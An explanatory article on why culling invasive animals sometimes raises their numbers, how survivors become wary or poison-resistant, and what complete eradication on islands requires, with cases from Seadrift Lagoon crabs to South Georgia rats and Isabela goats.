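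Measured by crab numbers, the programme clearly backfired in 2014, when there were 2.4 times as many crabs as at the start, but it probably did not backfire over the decade. The surge lasted one year because the young crabs grew up and began eating the next generation. Continued trapping then held numbers down from 2015 to 2018. Grosholz and colleagues put the later population at 30,000 to 50,000 and also at about 30% of the peak, which would be 90,000. Either figure is lower than the original 125,000. The paper's title includes "hydra effect", which usually means a lasting rise in average numbers, but the lagoon did not show such a rise.

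### Smallmouth bass in an Adirondack lake

A longer-lasting increase occurred in Little Moose Lake in New York State after Cornell University researchers began removing introduced smallmouth bass in 2000 to help the native lake trout. According to Scientific American's *Evolution Shocks Scientists in an Electric Battle against Invasive Bass*, they stun the lake's fish with electricity from a boat twice a year, keep the bass and leave the other species to recover. Matson's *Cornell research contains unexpected lessons for managing invasive fish* reports that they have removed as much as a quarter of the bass in a year.

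In *Overcompensatory response of a smallmouth bass (Micropterus dolomieu) population to harvest*, Zipkin, Sullivan and colleagues (2008) found that there were more bass after seven years of removal than before, mainly because there were more immature ones. To see whether removal could cause such a rise, they built a model using 54 years of data from a lake in Ontario. In the model, numbers were most likely to increase if each spawning fish produced many young when spawners were scarce and enough of those young survived to maturity.

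The increase was still present after 20 years. *Eradication efforts catalyze rapid evolution in an invasive predatory fish* (2025), led by Liam Zarri, reports that the programme had by then nearly doubled the bass's annual death rate and produced a larger population of mostly young fish. Some of this reflects genetic change towards earlier breeding, so reduced competition doesn't fully explain the later increase. There was also no comparable lake where researchers left the bass alone, so the evidence is weaker than for the crabs. Still, a change in the weather or food supply would have to last a long time to explain two decades of high numbers.

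The programme aimed to eliminate the bass and ended up with more of them, but it seems to have reduced the harm they did. In Wired2fish's *Eradication efforts create mutant smallmouth bass*, Zarri says the bass now weigh less in total than they used to. Most are one or two years old and eat mainly invertebrates, so they compete less with native fish for minnows, and the native species are growing faster. Matson reports more mixed results. Most native species became relatively more common in the first few years, but some fared better than others over the full 20, and lake trout took the longest to benefit.

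### Cats in Tasmania

In the forests of southern Tasmania, cats from outside probably refilled the areas that trappers had cleared. According to Johnson's *Cullers beware*, Billie Lazenby and colleagues surveyed feral cats in four large areas, then trapped and removed cats from two of them for a year. Automatic cameras showed that the trapped areas then had more cats than before. The traps had caught many cats at first and then very few, which looked like success, but the new cats were not entering the traps.

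Johnson explains this as reinvasion, in which young cats moved in from the surrounding forest after the trappers removed the resident adults that had kept them out. Replacing each dead resident with one newcomer would only restore the original number. For the population to increase, several newcomers must settle where one dominant adult used to live, at least until they begin driving each other out.

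Cat numbers rose in the trapped areas but may not have risen across the region. If no cats replaced the newcomers in the places they left, trapping moved cats around while reducing the total. Johnson argues that most of the young cats would otherwise have died, in which case the total could have risen too. Telling which happened would require counts in the surrounding forest. The experiment also had only two trapped areas, so it is better evidence that light trapping can fail in open country than of how large the increase usually is.

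According to ScienceAlert's *Culling feral cats may actually increase their numbers, study suggests*, Lazenby said that the evidence for culling cats came almost entirely from islands, where no neighbouring cats can replace those killed. But Johnson mentions a British island where the ferret population doubled after trapping. He thinks young ferrets moved in there too, presumably from parts of the island that trappers hadn't cleared.

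### Telling offspring from newcomers

A rising count after a cull doesn't show whether the extra animals were born there or moved in from elsewhere, though several kinds of data can help distinguish the two. Heavier removal may overcome breeding, but animals will keep moving in until someone clears the neighbouring land or blocks their way.

| Evidence | If survivors bred back | If outsiders moved in |
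|---|---|---|
| Age of the new animals | Very young at first | Old enough to travel |
| Timing of the increase | After a breeding season | At any time, even within weeks |
| Tags on all residents before the cull | New adults appear only once the young have grown up | Untagged adults appear at once |
| Genes | Match the original residents | Match the neighbours, if these differ |
| Numbers on neighbouring land | No change | May fall |

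There is good genetic evidence that the surge in crabs came from breeding within the lagoon rather than from larvae arriving by sea. Grosholz and colleagues compared 5,118 genetic markers in crabs from the lagoon and five other sites along the Pacific coast. The lagoon's crabs differed from all the others, which did not differ detectably from one another. The difference was the same in 2011 as in 2015–16, after the surge. If hundreds of thousands of larvae had come in from the sea, the later lagoon crabs should have been genetically closer to those elsewhere. The team sampled only 12 crabs per site each time, but that would probably have been enough to detect a mass arrival.

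The bass increase was mainly in immature fish, which also points to breeding back. The cat evidence is less direct. Johnson's account mentions no genetic tests or tags, and the best clue is that new cats appeared while trapping continued.

Both processes can operate together. Strevens and Bonsall (2011), in *The impact of alternative harvesting strategies in a resource-consumer metapopulation*, studied linked laboratory populations and found that the region held more animals with harvesting than without it. They suggest that local losses favored animals that moved. In a case like this, watching one patch would mislead us about the whole system, and fencing off one patch would not necessarily reduce the total.

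### When continued removal holds numbers down

Most removals reduce the total population, even in species capable of overcompensation. Schröder and colleagues list 15 results in which killing animals increased some part of a population. The total fell in ten of these and rose in only three: the Little Moose bass, soil mites after the removal of eggs, and single-celled ciliates. Of the other two, one showed no fall in the total and one has no figures for it. Because Schröder and colleagues were collecting examples of increases, the share of all removals that raise the total is probably much lower. In *The hydra effect in predator-prey models* (2012), Sieber and Hilker found almost no evidence of hydra effects outside models.

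Heavy removal eventually leaves too few breeders to replace the losses, however well the survivors are doing. In the ciliate experiment, which used four removal rates from 10% to 70%, total numbers rose at 30%. Species that breed slowly reach that point at lower removal rates, which may help explain why culling reduced camel numbers across central Australia, one of the successes Johnson lists. Johnson's rule is that cullers must keep removing animals at least as fast as an uncrowded population can grow. But animals get harder to find as they get scarcer, so the removal rate tends to drop just when it needs to stay high.

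Green crabs have responded to trapping in different ways in different places. A model in *An integrated integral projection model (IPM2)* predicts that light trapping barely changes their numbers, while 2,800 of the most effective traps, set throughout the year, would reduce the population to 25% of its untrapped size and leave only crabs less than 60 millimetres wide. *Trapping Callinectes sapidus (Atlantic Blue Crab) in the Mediterranean* reports that coordinated trapping in Lummi Sea Pond in Washington State reduced green crabs for long enough to allow some short-term ecological recovery. It describes such successes as exceptions and says that rebounds are common even under intense trapping.

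Overcompensation is also unlikely where newborn animals are nearly as large as adults and eat the same food. Schröder and colleagues explain that the age groups then differ little, so removing animals from one does little to release another. Catching only the adults is risky in species at the other extreme, which have tiny young and large, cannibalistic adults. A trap that also caught juveniles would reduce the chance of a surge.

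The crab population in Seadrift Lagoon surged when trapping had brought it to its lowest level. It did not surge again over the next four years, while the team kept numbers moderate. This is a short record from one place, but it suggests that a team unable to catch the last few crabs might do better to leave enough adults to eat the young.

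## How survivors become wary or resistant

A trapping campaign that catches most of a population in its first week may catch almost nothing in its fourth. This is partly because fewer animals are left, but the survivors are also often harder to catch than the animals that died. Four processes can produce such survivors, and they are hard to tell apart in the field.

| Process | What happens | How fast | Whether it fades | How to recognise it |
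|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Removal takes the easily caught animals and leaves those that were always wary | Within one campaign | Yes, as new animals are born or arrive, unless they inherit the trait | No individual changes its behaviour |
| Individual learning | An animal survives a near miss and avoids whatever caused it | After as little as one experience | Yes, when the animal forgets or dies | The same animal behaves differently before and after |
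| Social learning | Animals pick up avoidance from others | Faster than they could all have near misses of their own | It can outlast the animals that started it | Animals with no bad experience avoid the danger once they have mixed with those that have |
| Selection | Survivors breed and pass on the traits that saved them | Over generations | Slowly, and perhaps only if the trait is costly | Young raised away from the danger still have the trait |

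Waiting a few years may solve a problem caused by learning, but it will do little about one caused by selection.

### Sorting

Suppose a population has 90 animals that are easy to catch and 10 that are wary. Each round of trapping removes 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the wary ones.

| After round | Easy | Wary | Total | Share wary | Removed in that round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 10% | – |
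| 1 | 18 | 8 | 26 | 31% | 74% |
| 2 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 10 | 64% | 62% |
| 3 | 0.7 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 88% | 42% |

After three rounds, 5.8% of the animals remain, and about 88% of these are wary, although no animal has learned anything. A manager who saw the first round remove 74% of the animals and expected each later round to remove the same share would have predicted fewer than two survivors. It takes 11 rounds to bring the expected number of survivors below one, whereas three would be enough if all the animals were easy to catch.

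Sorting alone can't make a removal backfire, because it never adds a wary animal. In the example, the number of wary animals falls by almost half. Sorting becomes a danger to later campaigns when the survivors breed. If wariness isn't inherited, the population grows back with its original mixture, and a second campaign of three rounds again leaves 5.8% of the animals. If the young are always as wary as their parents, the regrown population is 88% wary, and the same campaign leaves 45%.

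### Learning from a near miss

A rat that eats a little fast-acting poison and falls ill may refuse that food afterwards. Pest controllers call this bait shyness. The rat may be avoiding either the poison or the food that carried it, and if it is avoiding the food, a new poison in the same bait will fail too. *Some laboratory observations on the toxicity and acceptability of norbormide* describes experiments from the 1960s that examined both possibilities with individually caged wild rats and two poisons.

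Learning is harder to demonstrate in the wild. Hunters in western Canada are much less likely to shoot older female elk than younger ones, and they hardly ever kill those over nine or ten. This could be because hunters shoot the bold elk young, leaving the cautious ones to grow old. Thurfjell, Ciuti and Boyce (2017), in *Learning from the mistakes of others*, tracked 49 females by satellite through at least two hunting seasons each. They compared two kinds of statistical model. One kept each elk's age fixed at capture, so it included only differences between animals, and the other let an elk's behaviour change as it aged. The best model was of the second kind. Older elk moved less, used steeper ground during the hunting season, especially when bowhunters were about, and kept to forest near roads.

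Thurfjell and colleagues conclude that sorting and learning both contribute, but the evidence for learning is less direct than that suggests. For movement, a model in which all elk changed with age in the same way was barely better than one with no change, and for the use of steep ground and forest it was worse. The large improvement came from letting each elk change in its own way, and individuals can change for many reasons besides hunters. Elk may also slow down because they are older, though that wouldn't explain why they behaved differently in bow and rifle seasons.

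Moose provide a better test because researchers know which females lost a calf to hunters. According to *Naivety dies with the calf*, these females changed how close they stayed to roads and settlements in the next hunting season. The loss often explained their behaviour better than age did.

The most famous elusive rat is harder to interpret. In a New Zealand experiment, researchers released a single Norway rat on a rat-free island of 9.5 hectares and then tried to catch it. It explored the island, swam 400 metres to another one, and evaded capture for 18 weeks, until the team combined several detection and trapping methods. Sorting can't explain this, because the rat had entered a trap before. The Mail & Guardian reports that the researchers had first caught it on a different island with a trap baited with chocolate.

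The rat may have learned from that first capture. Or it may have been no warier than any other rat, and hard to catch only because it was alone with plenty of food and had little reason to visit a trap. The last survivors are hard to find even when none of them is wary. One rat can't show which explanation is right, or how long a typical rat would last.

### Learning from one another

The best numerical attempt to separate these processes is *Adaptation of sperm whales to open-boat whalers*, in which Whitehead, Smith and Rendell used the logbooks of American ships that hunted in the North Pacific in the nineteenth century. The logbooks cover 77,749 days at sea, and crews sighted sperm whales on 2,405 of them. In the first few years after whalers reached a region, the number of whales they harpooned per day with a sighting fell by about 58%.

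The first whalers to reach a North Pacific region do not seem to have been much better at their job than those who came later. Elsewhere in the world, the early ships caught 0.80 whales per sighting day and the later ones caught 0.77.

The sorting model fitted the data poorly. It came close only if 2.2% of the whales were so vulnerable that whalers harpooned every one they sighted, while the rest had a 1.6% chance of being hit. Individual learning was too slow to explain the fall in the harpooning rate, which happened before most whales had met a whaler. A model of social learning fitted best. Sperm whales live in family units, and about two units usually travel together. The model assumes that if either unit has met whalers before, the whole group behaves like an experienced one.

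This is good but indirect evidence that learning spread between families. The individual and social learning models have the same form, but the social one runs about twice as fast. At the encounter rate Whitehead and colleagues estimated, individual learning predicts a decline with a time scale of nearly nine years, and social learning predicts one of about four years. The decline recorded in the logbooks had a time scale of 2.4 years, so social learning is the closest of the candidate explanations but still too slow to account for the decline by itself. The social model fitted best across the plausible range of encounter rates, but Whitehead and colleagues accept that a combination of the other causes might also produce a steep decline.

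A culled population could also seem warier without any animal becoming warier, if bold animals move away and cautious ones stay. *Sperm whales habituate to research vessels engaged in photoidentification* points out the reverse possibility, that animals may seem to get used to boats because the less tolerant ones have left.

### Rats that refuse bait

On two farms in Hampshire, researchers fitted rats with radio transmitters before putting out calciferol, a poison to which rats have no inherited resistance. At least 20 to 50% survived, despite repeated and easy access to the bait. In their 1993 paper, the researchers concluded that the survivors' behaviour had stopped them from eating a fatal dose, and that unusually strong neophobia (avoidance of anything new) might be enough to explain it. Before the poisoning, the survivors had ranged over shorter distances than the rats that died.

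Researchers call this wariness behavioural resistance, although it doesn't involve tolerating poison. It isn't clear from the tracking whether the rats inherited their caution from generations that survived poisoning or learned it from earlier bait. To find out, researchers would have to raise young from these farms and from unpoisoned places under the same conditions and compare how they respond to new food.

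Mice in small areas of Birmingham and London refused all cereals, poisoned or not, so baiting failed until pest controllers discovered what the mice would eat. Researchers suspected a genetic cause.

### Inherited resistance to poison

Selection is much easier to prove when the gene is known. Most rat and mouse poisons are anticoagulants, which block an enzyme that recycles vitamin K. Without vitamin K the blood can't clot, and the animal dies of internal bleeding. The gene for this enzyme is called *VKORC1*, and some mutations in it change the enzyme's shape so that the poison binds to it less well.

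Manufacturers introduced the first anticoagulants in the early 1950s, and British researchers observed resistant rodents by the end of the decade. Stronger, second-generation anticoagulants followed in the 1970s, but some mutations now protect rodents against several of those too.

BPCA, the trade association of British pest controllers, reports that 77.9% of 489 rats and 94.6% of 129 mice tested between 2009 and 2022 had mutations known to weaken the effect of anticoagulants. The figure for rats was 73.7% in the following year, according to BPCA's *New data suggests that 74% of rats and mice sampled were resistant* (2023). The true shares could be lower, since people have more reason to send in a rat from a farm where poison has failed. The National Gamekeepers' Organisation says that surveys from 2020 to 2022 found one severe mutation at 30 new sites in England, but the same bias could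 account for some of this apparent spread.

A rat has two copies of each gene. If every rat in a population carries two copies of a resistance mutation, poison has probably killed all the rats that were even partly susceptible, according to The Pig Site's *Rodenticide resistance on the rise* (2018). This selection leaves few or no susceptible genes in the population, so resistance can't fade unless susceptible rats move in. Buckle, Jones and colleagues note in *The Hampshire-Berkshire focus of L120Q anticoagulant resistance in the Norway rat* that resistance has lasted for forty years around the border of the two counties.

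Rats and mice in American cities have responded differently to the same poisons. In *Distribution and frequency of Vkorc1 polymorphisms in house mice and Norway rats*, Yu, Toledo and colleagues (2026) tested animals collected in the north-eastern United States between 2021 and 2025. Of 147 mice, 69% carried a mutation known to cause resistance. None of the 143 rats did, though three had a new mutation whose effect nobody has tested. Most sites whose poisoning history was known had used the same second-generation poison for both species.

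Yu and colleagues mention two possible explanations but can't decide between them. The American rats may descend from a few European founders that lacked the mutations. Rats are also wary of new objects, whereas mice are drawn to them. Rats that don't eat the bait gain nothing from resisting it, so wariness could have weakened the selection for resistance. An earlier national survey found resistance mutations in 29% of mice and 7% of rats, but it sampled different places, so the two surveys don't show a trend.

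A resistance mutation doesn't guarantee that poison will fail. On some English farms, the known resistance was too weak to explain how poorly poisoning had worked, and researchers concluded that reinvasion and reluctance to eat the bait had contributed.

Resistance in rats, like resistance in insects that survive spraying, makes a poison less useful but doesn't by itself make poisoning backfire. *Rattus population genomics across the Haida Gwaii archipelago* calls long-term poisoning to reduce rats ineffective, because the survivors breed faster and evolve resistance or neophobia. That is too sweeping, since a poison that still kills a quarter of the rats may be worth using. For poisoning to backfire, it would have to do some additional harm. Alan Buckle, who chairs the British industry's campaign for responsible use of these poisons, warns that resistant rats can live for a long time with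 poison in their bodies, and predators may then eat them. If that killed enough owls and other predators, rat numbers could end up higher than before, but none of these surveys measured this.

### What managers do about it

Pest controllers can put out unpoisoned food first, so that the bait is no longer new when they add the poison. Animals can get used to harmless things, as the sperm whales off the Galápagos did when they let research boats come slightly closer with experience. Unpoisoned food works against neophobia, but not when animals dislike the food itself, as the mice that refused cereals did. Where rats ignore bait for other reasons, its position can matter more than its taste. In one set of farm trials, even the least palatable baits controlled the rats once the controllers put the bait in burrow entrances.

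A slow-acting poison prevents bait shyness. Anticoagulants usually take several days to make a rat ill, by which time it has eaten many other things and doesn't connect the illness with the bait. A potent poison also makes a rat less likely to survive eating a small amount of bait. In *Rat eradication comes within a whisker!*, Amos, Nichols and colleagues (2016) tested the anticoagulant brodifacoum on Pacific rats. The dose in half a bait pellet killed every rat, and half that dose killed seven out of eight.

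Slow poisons are widely used because they keep animals from learning to avoid bait, but this wide use spreads resistance. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend alternating different types of poison and combining them with traps, better sanitation and sealed buildings. Resistance to one method doesn't necessarily help an animal escape the others. *NEPA Final EA Wake Atoll Rat Eradication Program* (2021), a plan for clearing rats from the Pacific atoll, included bait in burrows, in trees and on floating stations, with traps and alternative poisons for any survivors.

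Managers planning a thorough campaign also try to avoid light removal beforehand. In the sorting example, suppose that a light first round kills 18 of the 90 easy animals and frightens another 18 into becoming wary, leaving 54 easy animals and 28 wary ones. Three full rounds then leave about 15 animals, compared with 5.8 if the managers had skipped the light round.

The main campaign would have killed nearly all the easy animals anyway. Each had only a 0.8% chance of surviving, so killing one early makes little difference, but frightening one raises its chance to 51%. With these numbers, the early round makes the final result worse unless it kills at least 63 easy animals for each one it frightens. If no main campaign follows, the early round still helps, because it leaves 82 animals instead of 100. Near misses do the most harm when the campaign would otherwise have been close to complete.

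Wild pigs live in groups. Trappers often wait until a whole group is feeding inside a large pen before they close the gate, so that no pig outside can learn from the capture.

### Whether a failed attempt makes the next one harder

There is little evidence from islands that a failed eradication makes the next one less likely to succeed, which we would expect if near misses and selection were very damaging. In *Factors leading to successful island rodent eradications following initial failure*, Samaniego, Kappes and colleagues (2021) found 17 islands where people had tried more than once to eradicate rats or mice with poison. The eradications eventually succeeded on 14 of them: 12 at the second attempt and two at the third. The 71% success rate for second attempts is not far below the 80% that Amos and colleagues give for 719 rodent eradication operations worldwide, even though islands where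 a first attempt failed are probably harder than average.

Several of the successes came a year or two after the failure, so learned wariness would have had little time to fade. Teams cleared Low Cay in the Caribbean and two Australian islands, Crocus and Primrose, a year after failing there, and two islands in the Seychelles after two years.

The record shows that a failed attempt rarely makes success impossible, but it can't rule out that failure makes later attempts harder. The second attempts usually used better methods, so they could have succeeded even if the rats had become warier. Managers are also more likely to return to an island where they expect to succeed, and the review leaves out islands that nobody tried again. Samaniego and colleagues found faults such as gaps in bait coverage in all the failed attempts, but people look harder for mistakes after a failure, and some of the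 same faults occurred in successful attempts.

Henderson Island in the South Pacific allows a more direct test of selection. In August 2011 helicopters dropped 75 tonnes of brodifacoum bait there. Amos and colleagues estimate from genetic samples taken before and after the drop that 60 to 80 rats survived. The population then recovered to between 50,000 and 100,000. If it was about that size before the drop, roughly one rat in a thousand survived, so any inherited trait that saved them should have been very common among their descendants.

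Two years later, the researchers caught 58 rats in live traps and gave 50 of them brodifacoum in peanut butter. They found no resistance, and all the rats finished the poisoned food within a day. This is strong evidence against inherited resistance but weaker evidence against inherited wariness, because the sample left out any rats that avoided traps, and peanut butter may tempt a rat that would ignore a pellet. Amos and colleagues think the survivors either never came across the bait or preferred natural food.

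On Wake Atoll, a first attempt in 2012 removed one rat species but not the Pacific rat. Later monitoring suggested that some breeding females had died late and that their young had left the nest when little bait remained. Those young rats survived because of when they emerged, and had no chance to become wary. Griffiths, Brown and colleagues (2019), who compared eight eradication attempts on tropical islands, likewise list breeding among the factors that can compound other problems and cause failure. The second attempt on Wake succeeded, and Island Conservation (2026), which helped carry it out, announced in April that the atoll was free of rats.

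Rats on these islands met the poison less often than rats on English farms or in American cities. A failed eradication exposes rats to it once or twice, followed by years without poison, whereas routine control exposes every generation. The evidence for lasting resistance comes almost entirely from places with routine control. A single failed attempt seems to do much less harm than decades of partial suppression by the same method.

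## What complete eradication requires

Eradication leaves no survivors to breed back, learn or evolve resistance, but a campaign that stops just short may have to start again. Bomford and O'Brien's *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*, a paper from the mid-1990s that draws on John Parkes's work with goats on New Zealand islands, sets out six conditions:

1. People remove animals faster than the population can grow, at every density.
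2. No newcomers arrive.
3. Every animal that can breed is at risk.
4. Searchers can detect the animals when few are left.
5. The benefits justify the cost better than those of control would.
6. Society supports the work.

Eradication cannot succeed without the first three. The others help managers decide whether to attempt it. How much detection matters depends on the method, because poison dropped from a helicopter can kill the last rat without anyone seeing it, but hunters have to find every goat.

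### How the conditions fail

The first condition can require killing a large share of the population every year. Culled populations of feral goats have grown by about 75% a year, so hunters would have to kill 43% of them every year just to keep the number level. Feral horse populations grow by 20% a year, so hunters would have to kill 17% of them.

The last animals are also the most expensive to find. *Archipelago-Wide Island Restoration in the Galápagos Islands* (Carrion, Donlan and colleagues, 2011) reports that hunters removed 79,579 goats from Santiago Island for $6.1 million. The last 1,000 goats cost about $2,000 each, and the others $52 each. A fixed budget can therefore run out before the last animals are gone.

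Removing goats from Raoul Island in New Zealand took 12 years. The survivors learned to avoid hunters and dogs, and the recovering vegetation gave them cover and enough food to nearly double their birth rate. Finding the last goat took hunters 1,000 days' work, on an island of less than 30 square kilometres. Bomford and O'Brien conclude that it is better to remove a population quickly. Stopping early can waste most of the effort. Keegan (1994) cites a prediction that a goat population cut by 80% could return to 90% of its original size in four years.

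New arrivals can re-establish a species even after a campaign has removed every individual. Of 27 supposedly successful insect eradications in California, 15 were of the same species, the oriental fruit fly. People took goats back to cleared islands in the Galápagos at least nine times after 2000, some to feed fishing crews and others to pressure the national park in a dispute over fishing permits.

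How far a species travels may matter more than how fast it breeds. In Britain, campaigns eradicated muskrats and coypus, which breed fast but spread slowly. A campaign against mink, which breed much more slowly, failed, probably because mink travel further.

If some animals never enter traps, adding more traps won't help. Hunters with dogs have been killing goats in New Zealand's Egmont National Park since 1925. In *Feral goat control in Egmont National Park, New Zealand*, Forsyth, Hone and colleagues (2003) found that kills per hunter per day fell from seven to less than one between 1961 and 1986. They say the main obstacle to eradication is uncertainty over whether hunters can put every goat at risk. Combining methods can solve this problem, as it did on New Zealand's Kapiti Island, where teams cleared possums with traps, poison and trained dogs.

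When nobody can detect a sparse population, managers don't know where to search or when to stop. After the 2011 poison drop on Henderson Island, people stayed for three months and saw no rats, although 60 to 80 had survived. Amos and colleagues report that a visitor saw a rat seven months after the drop.

Opposition can also stop a campaign that is technically feasible. The US Navy had to stop shooting goats from helicopters on San Clemente Island, off California, after a group called Give Our Animals Time sued. It had to use non-lethal methods instead, which didn't work, though the goats were eventually removed from the island. *Lessons from an eradication under multiple constraints of an island rat population* describes a campaign that placed bait stations by hand because strict regulations ruled out dropping bait from the air. The team also considered live trapping, which might have been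 more acceptable to the public, but rejected it partly because some rats might have been trap-shy.

### The record on islands

*The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication* (Spatz, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) covers 1,550 attempts to eradicate vertebrates from 998 islands between 1872 and 2019, and reports a success rate of 88%.

| Target | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate | Succeeded, then reinvaded |
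|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rats | 545 | 74 | 88% | 135 |
| Mice | 51 | 19 | 73% | 7 |
| Hoofed animals except pigs | 150 | 13 | 92% | 4 |
| Cats | 80 | 12 | 87% | 5 |
| Rabbits and hares | 74 | 7 | 91% | 1 |
| Stoats, weasels, mink and mongooses | 49 | 2 | 96% | 7 |
| All vertebrates | 1,081 | 146 | 88% | 167 |

The success rate leaves out islands that the animals later reinvaded. This is fair for judging whether a method can kill every animal, but misleading for judging whether the island will stay clear. Counting reinvasions as failures lowers the overall rate to 78% and the rate for rats to 72%.

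The record is also skewed towards places that suited the methods. Half of the successful rat eradications were on islands of about 10 hectares or less. Managers tend to choose islands where they expect to succeed, and they often don't report failures. Campaigns abandoned partway count as neither successes nor failures. The success rate on inhabited islands was 82%. A team cleared rats from inhabited Lord Howe Island in 2023, according to Scimex's *Lord Howe Island plants likely to recover now feral rats are gone* (2026). When Bomford and O'Brien wrote their paper, nobody had eradicated a well-established vertebrate pest from any continent, despite many attempts.

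So the 88% is not the chance of success in an arbitrary place. But easy islands can't fully explain the high rate, because the rate held fairly steady for decades while teams moved on to much larger islands. Landcare Research's *Start and stop rules in pest eradication* advises managers to look for precedents involving the same pest in similar circumstances, which are a better guide than the global average.

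### Rats on South Georgia and mice on Gough

South Georgia, a British territory in the South Atlantic, had rodents on 1,068 square kilometres of land. This was too much to treat in one season, but glaciers that rats cannot cross divide the island into separate areas. Helicopters spread poisoned bait over 128 square kilometres in 2011, 580 in 2013 and 360 in 2015, according to *Leading the way to Marion* by Martin, the project's director. The team left many rats alive during those four years, but the glaciers kept them out of the cleared areas.

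The team took several precautions against missing any rats. Helicopters spread a thin layer of bait over all the ice-free land, a heavier one over the vegetation, where most rats lived, and a third along the coast. Eradication teams usually work in winter, when natural food is scarce, but on South Georgia deep snow might have buried the bait. The team therefore began baiting in late summer, after most of the breeding season. Martin and Richardson report in *Rodent eradication scaled up* that signs of live rats disappeared within about a week in the first and last phases.

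Years after the first phase, people found signs of a single rat in fresh snow near the island's main base, a few days after two ships had docked. The team quickly spread bait around the base and found no further sign of the rat. The poison also killed birds from seven of the 30 breeding species, but ACAP's *Ridding an island of rats and mice in the South Atlantic* reports that all the populations seem to have recovered within five years.

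Gough Island, also in the South Atlantic, is much smaller, at about 65 square kilometres. Its mice eat seabird chicks alive. In June 2021 helicopters began the first of three bait drops. *Mice squeak through eradication attempt on Gough Island* (Samaniego, 2022) gives a timeline. By the second drop, bait had vanished from the lowlands, although monitoring had found no mice. After the third, the team confirmed that slugs were eating the bait. Three months after the team left, a camera recorded a mouse, and the Gough Island Restoration Programme later caught others at several sites.

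The slugs may not fully explain the failure. A similar attempt on Midway Atoll in the Pacific failed in 2023, and specialists met later that year to compare the two. In *Factors Contributing to Recent House Mouse Eradication Failures on Islands*, Springer, Wolfaardt and colleagues (2024) report that they found no single cause but did find support for two explanations: some mice could not get enough bait because other animals ate it, and some would not eat enough because they preferred other food, including seabirds. Mice also nibble at many foods and need more of this poison for their weight than rats do, so a mouse has to keep returning to the bait while it lasts.

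The South Georgia project also cleared mice from 49 square kilometres, using smaller pellets with two and a half times the concentration of poison used on Gough. Weak bait is therefore a plausible cause of the failure on Gough, but many earlier mouse eradications had succeeded with equally weak bait. Specialists were still discussing the problem at a workshop in New Zealand in February 2026 (Cooper, 2026, *The Mouse-Free Marion Project continued to spread the word during 2026*).

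An overall shortage of bait is also unlikely to explain the failure on Henderson, where helicopters had dropped hundreds of pellets for every rat. Genetic tests ruled out rats arriving from another island, so the most likely explanation is still that a few rats missed or ignored the bait.

| Island | Area treated | Approximate cost | Cost per hectare | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Georgia | 1,068 km² | £7.5–10 million | £70–94 | Rats and mice gone |
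| Henderson | 43 km² | £1.5 million | £350 | 60–80 rats survived |
| Gough | 65 km² | More than £9 million | About £1,400 | An unknown number of mice survived |

The Gough figure comes from Science Times' *Gough Island Mice Still At Large* (2021). For South Georgia, Martin gives the lower figure, and *Eradication Projects / Rats & Mice*, a page by the island's government (GSGSSI), gives the higher one. The failures cost far more per hectare than the success, partly because even a small remote island needs ships and helicopters. Gough's team also kept native birds in captivity to protect them from the poison. These costs suggest that spending more per hectare doesn't make up for animals that cannot or will not eat the bait.

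### Judas goats on Isabela

When animals live in groups, hunters can use one to find the others. With goats, they catch one, sterilise it, fit it with a radio collar and release it. This "Judas goat" looks for company, so hunters can track its signal, shoot any wild goats they find with it and leave it alive to find more. In the Galápagos, some Judas goats were "Mata Hari" goats, sterilised females with hormone implants that kept them in heat for longer.

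The method helped clear the northern part of Isabela, the largest island in the Galápagos at almost 4,600 square kilometres. Helicopter crews shot 55,657 goats on the island in a little over a year. As the goats got scarcer, they became wary and hid in bushes, caves and lava tunnels. The team then released more than 700 Judas goats and checked on them 5,470 times over 465 days. Carrion and colleagues report that hunters shot 3,439 wild goats in the company of Judas goats and another 1,085 nearby. These made up only 7% of the goats killed, but helicopter hunting had missed them.

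Hunters shot the last wild goat in northern Isabela in December 2005. The whole campaign on the island cost $4.1 million, or about $9 per hectare, compared with $110 on Santiago, where hunters worked mostly on foot. Goats remained in the south, beyond a strip of lava more than 10 kilometres long. The team left 266 Judas goats on the island to help find survivors and newcomers. Further work in the south over the next few years removed 50 goats and 125 donkeys for $318,000.

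Judas animals don't work for every species. Bomford and O'Brien say the technique fails with feral pigs, which are less sociable, and may miss solitary female goats. It also becomes less efficient near the end of an eradication, when Judas goats increasingly find one another. On Isabela, the team caught Judas goats that had found each other and moved them to empty areas.

### How sure a team can be that it has finished

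A search that finds nothing makes it more likely that an area is clear, but never proves it. Suppose a team thinks there is an 80% chance that it has killed every animal, and that any one survey would find survivors half the time if there were any. If three independent surveys find nothing, the chance that the area is clear rises to about 97%.

Of 1,000 such campaigns, 800 would have cleared the area and 200 would have left survivors. Three surveys would all miss the survivors in one-eighth of those 200 cases, or 25. That leaves 825 campaigns with three empty surveys, of which 800 really succeeded, so the chance that the area is clear has risen to about 97%. In general, if *p* is the initial probability that the area is clear, *d* is the chance that one survey detects survivors and *n* is the number of surveys:

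probability clear = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)^*n*)

The quality of the surveys can matter more than their number. A single empty survey that had a 90% chance of finding survivors raises the probability of eradication from 80% to almost 98%, slightly higher than the three weaker ones do. The result also depends on the starting estimate. If a team working on mice starts from the 73% success rate for mouse eradications, the same three empty surveys raise the probability to only about 96%.

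The formula assumes that each survey has an independent chance of finding survivors. Wary animals can violate this assumption, because a rat that avoids a tracking tunnel in March will probably avoid it in June. In the extreme case, every survey would detect the same half of the surviving populations and miss the rest. The second and third surveys would then add nothing, and the probability would stay at 89%. This is a good reason to search with several methods.

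Waiting also helps, because a few survivors are hard to find until they multiply. On Henderson, the rats returned to two-thirds of their former abundance within two years, according to *Recovery of introduced Pacific rats following a failed eradication attempt*. Teams that use poison usually wait up to two years before declaring success. More than two years after the last bait drop, the South Georgia team searched for six months with over 4,600 detection devices and three trained dogs. The government declared the island free of rodents in May 2018.

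At some point another survey costs more than it is likely to save. In the example, after three empty surveys there is a 3% chance that survivors remain, so a fourth has only a 1.5% chance of finding any. If finding them now rather than later would save £1 million, the survey is worth about £15,000.

### When control is the better choice

Eradication has a large upfront cost and benefits that could last forever, whereas control costs less each year but never ends. Economists usually discount future costs and benefits, counting them for less the further away they are. Bomford and O'Brien describe a hypothetical eradication that costs $16 per hectare a year for ten years, then brings benefits of $8 a year forever. Without discounting, it breaks even after 30 years. At a discount rate of 10%, it never breaks even, because the benefits are worth about $31 today and the costs about $98.

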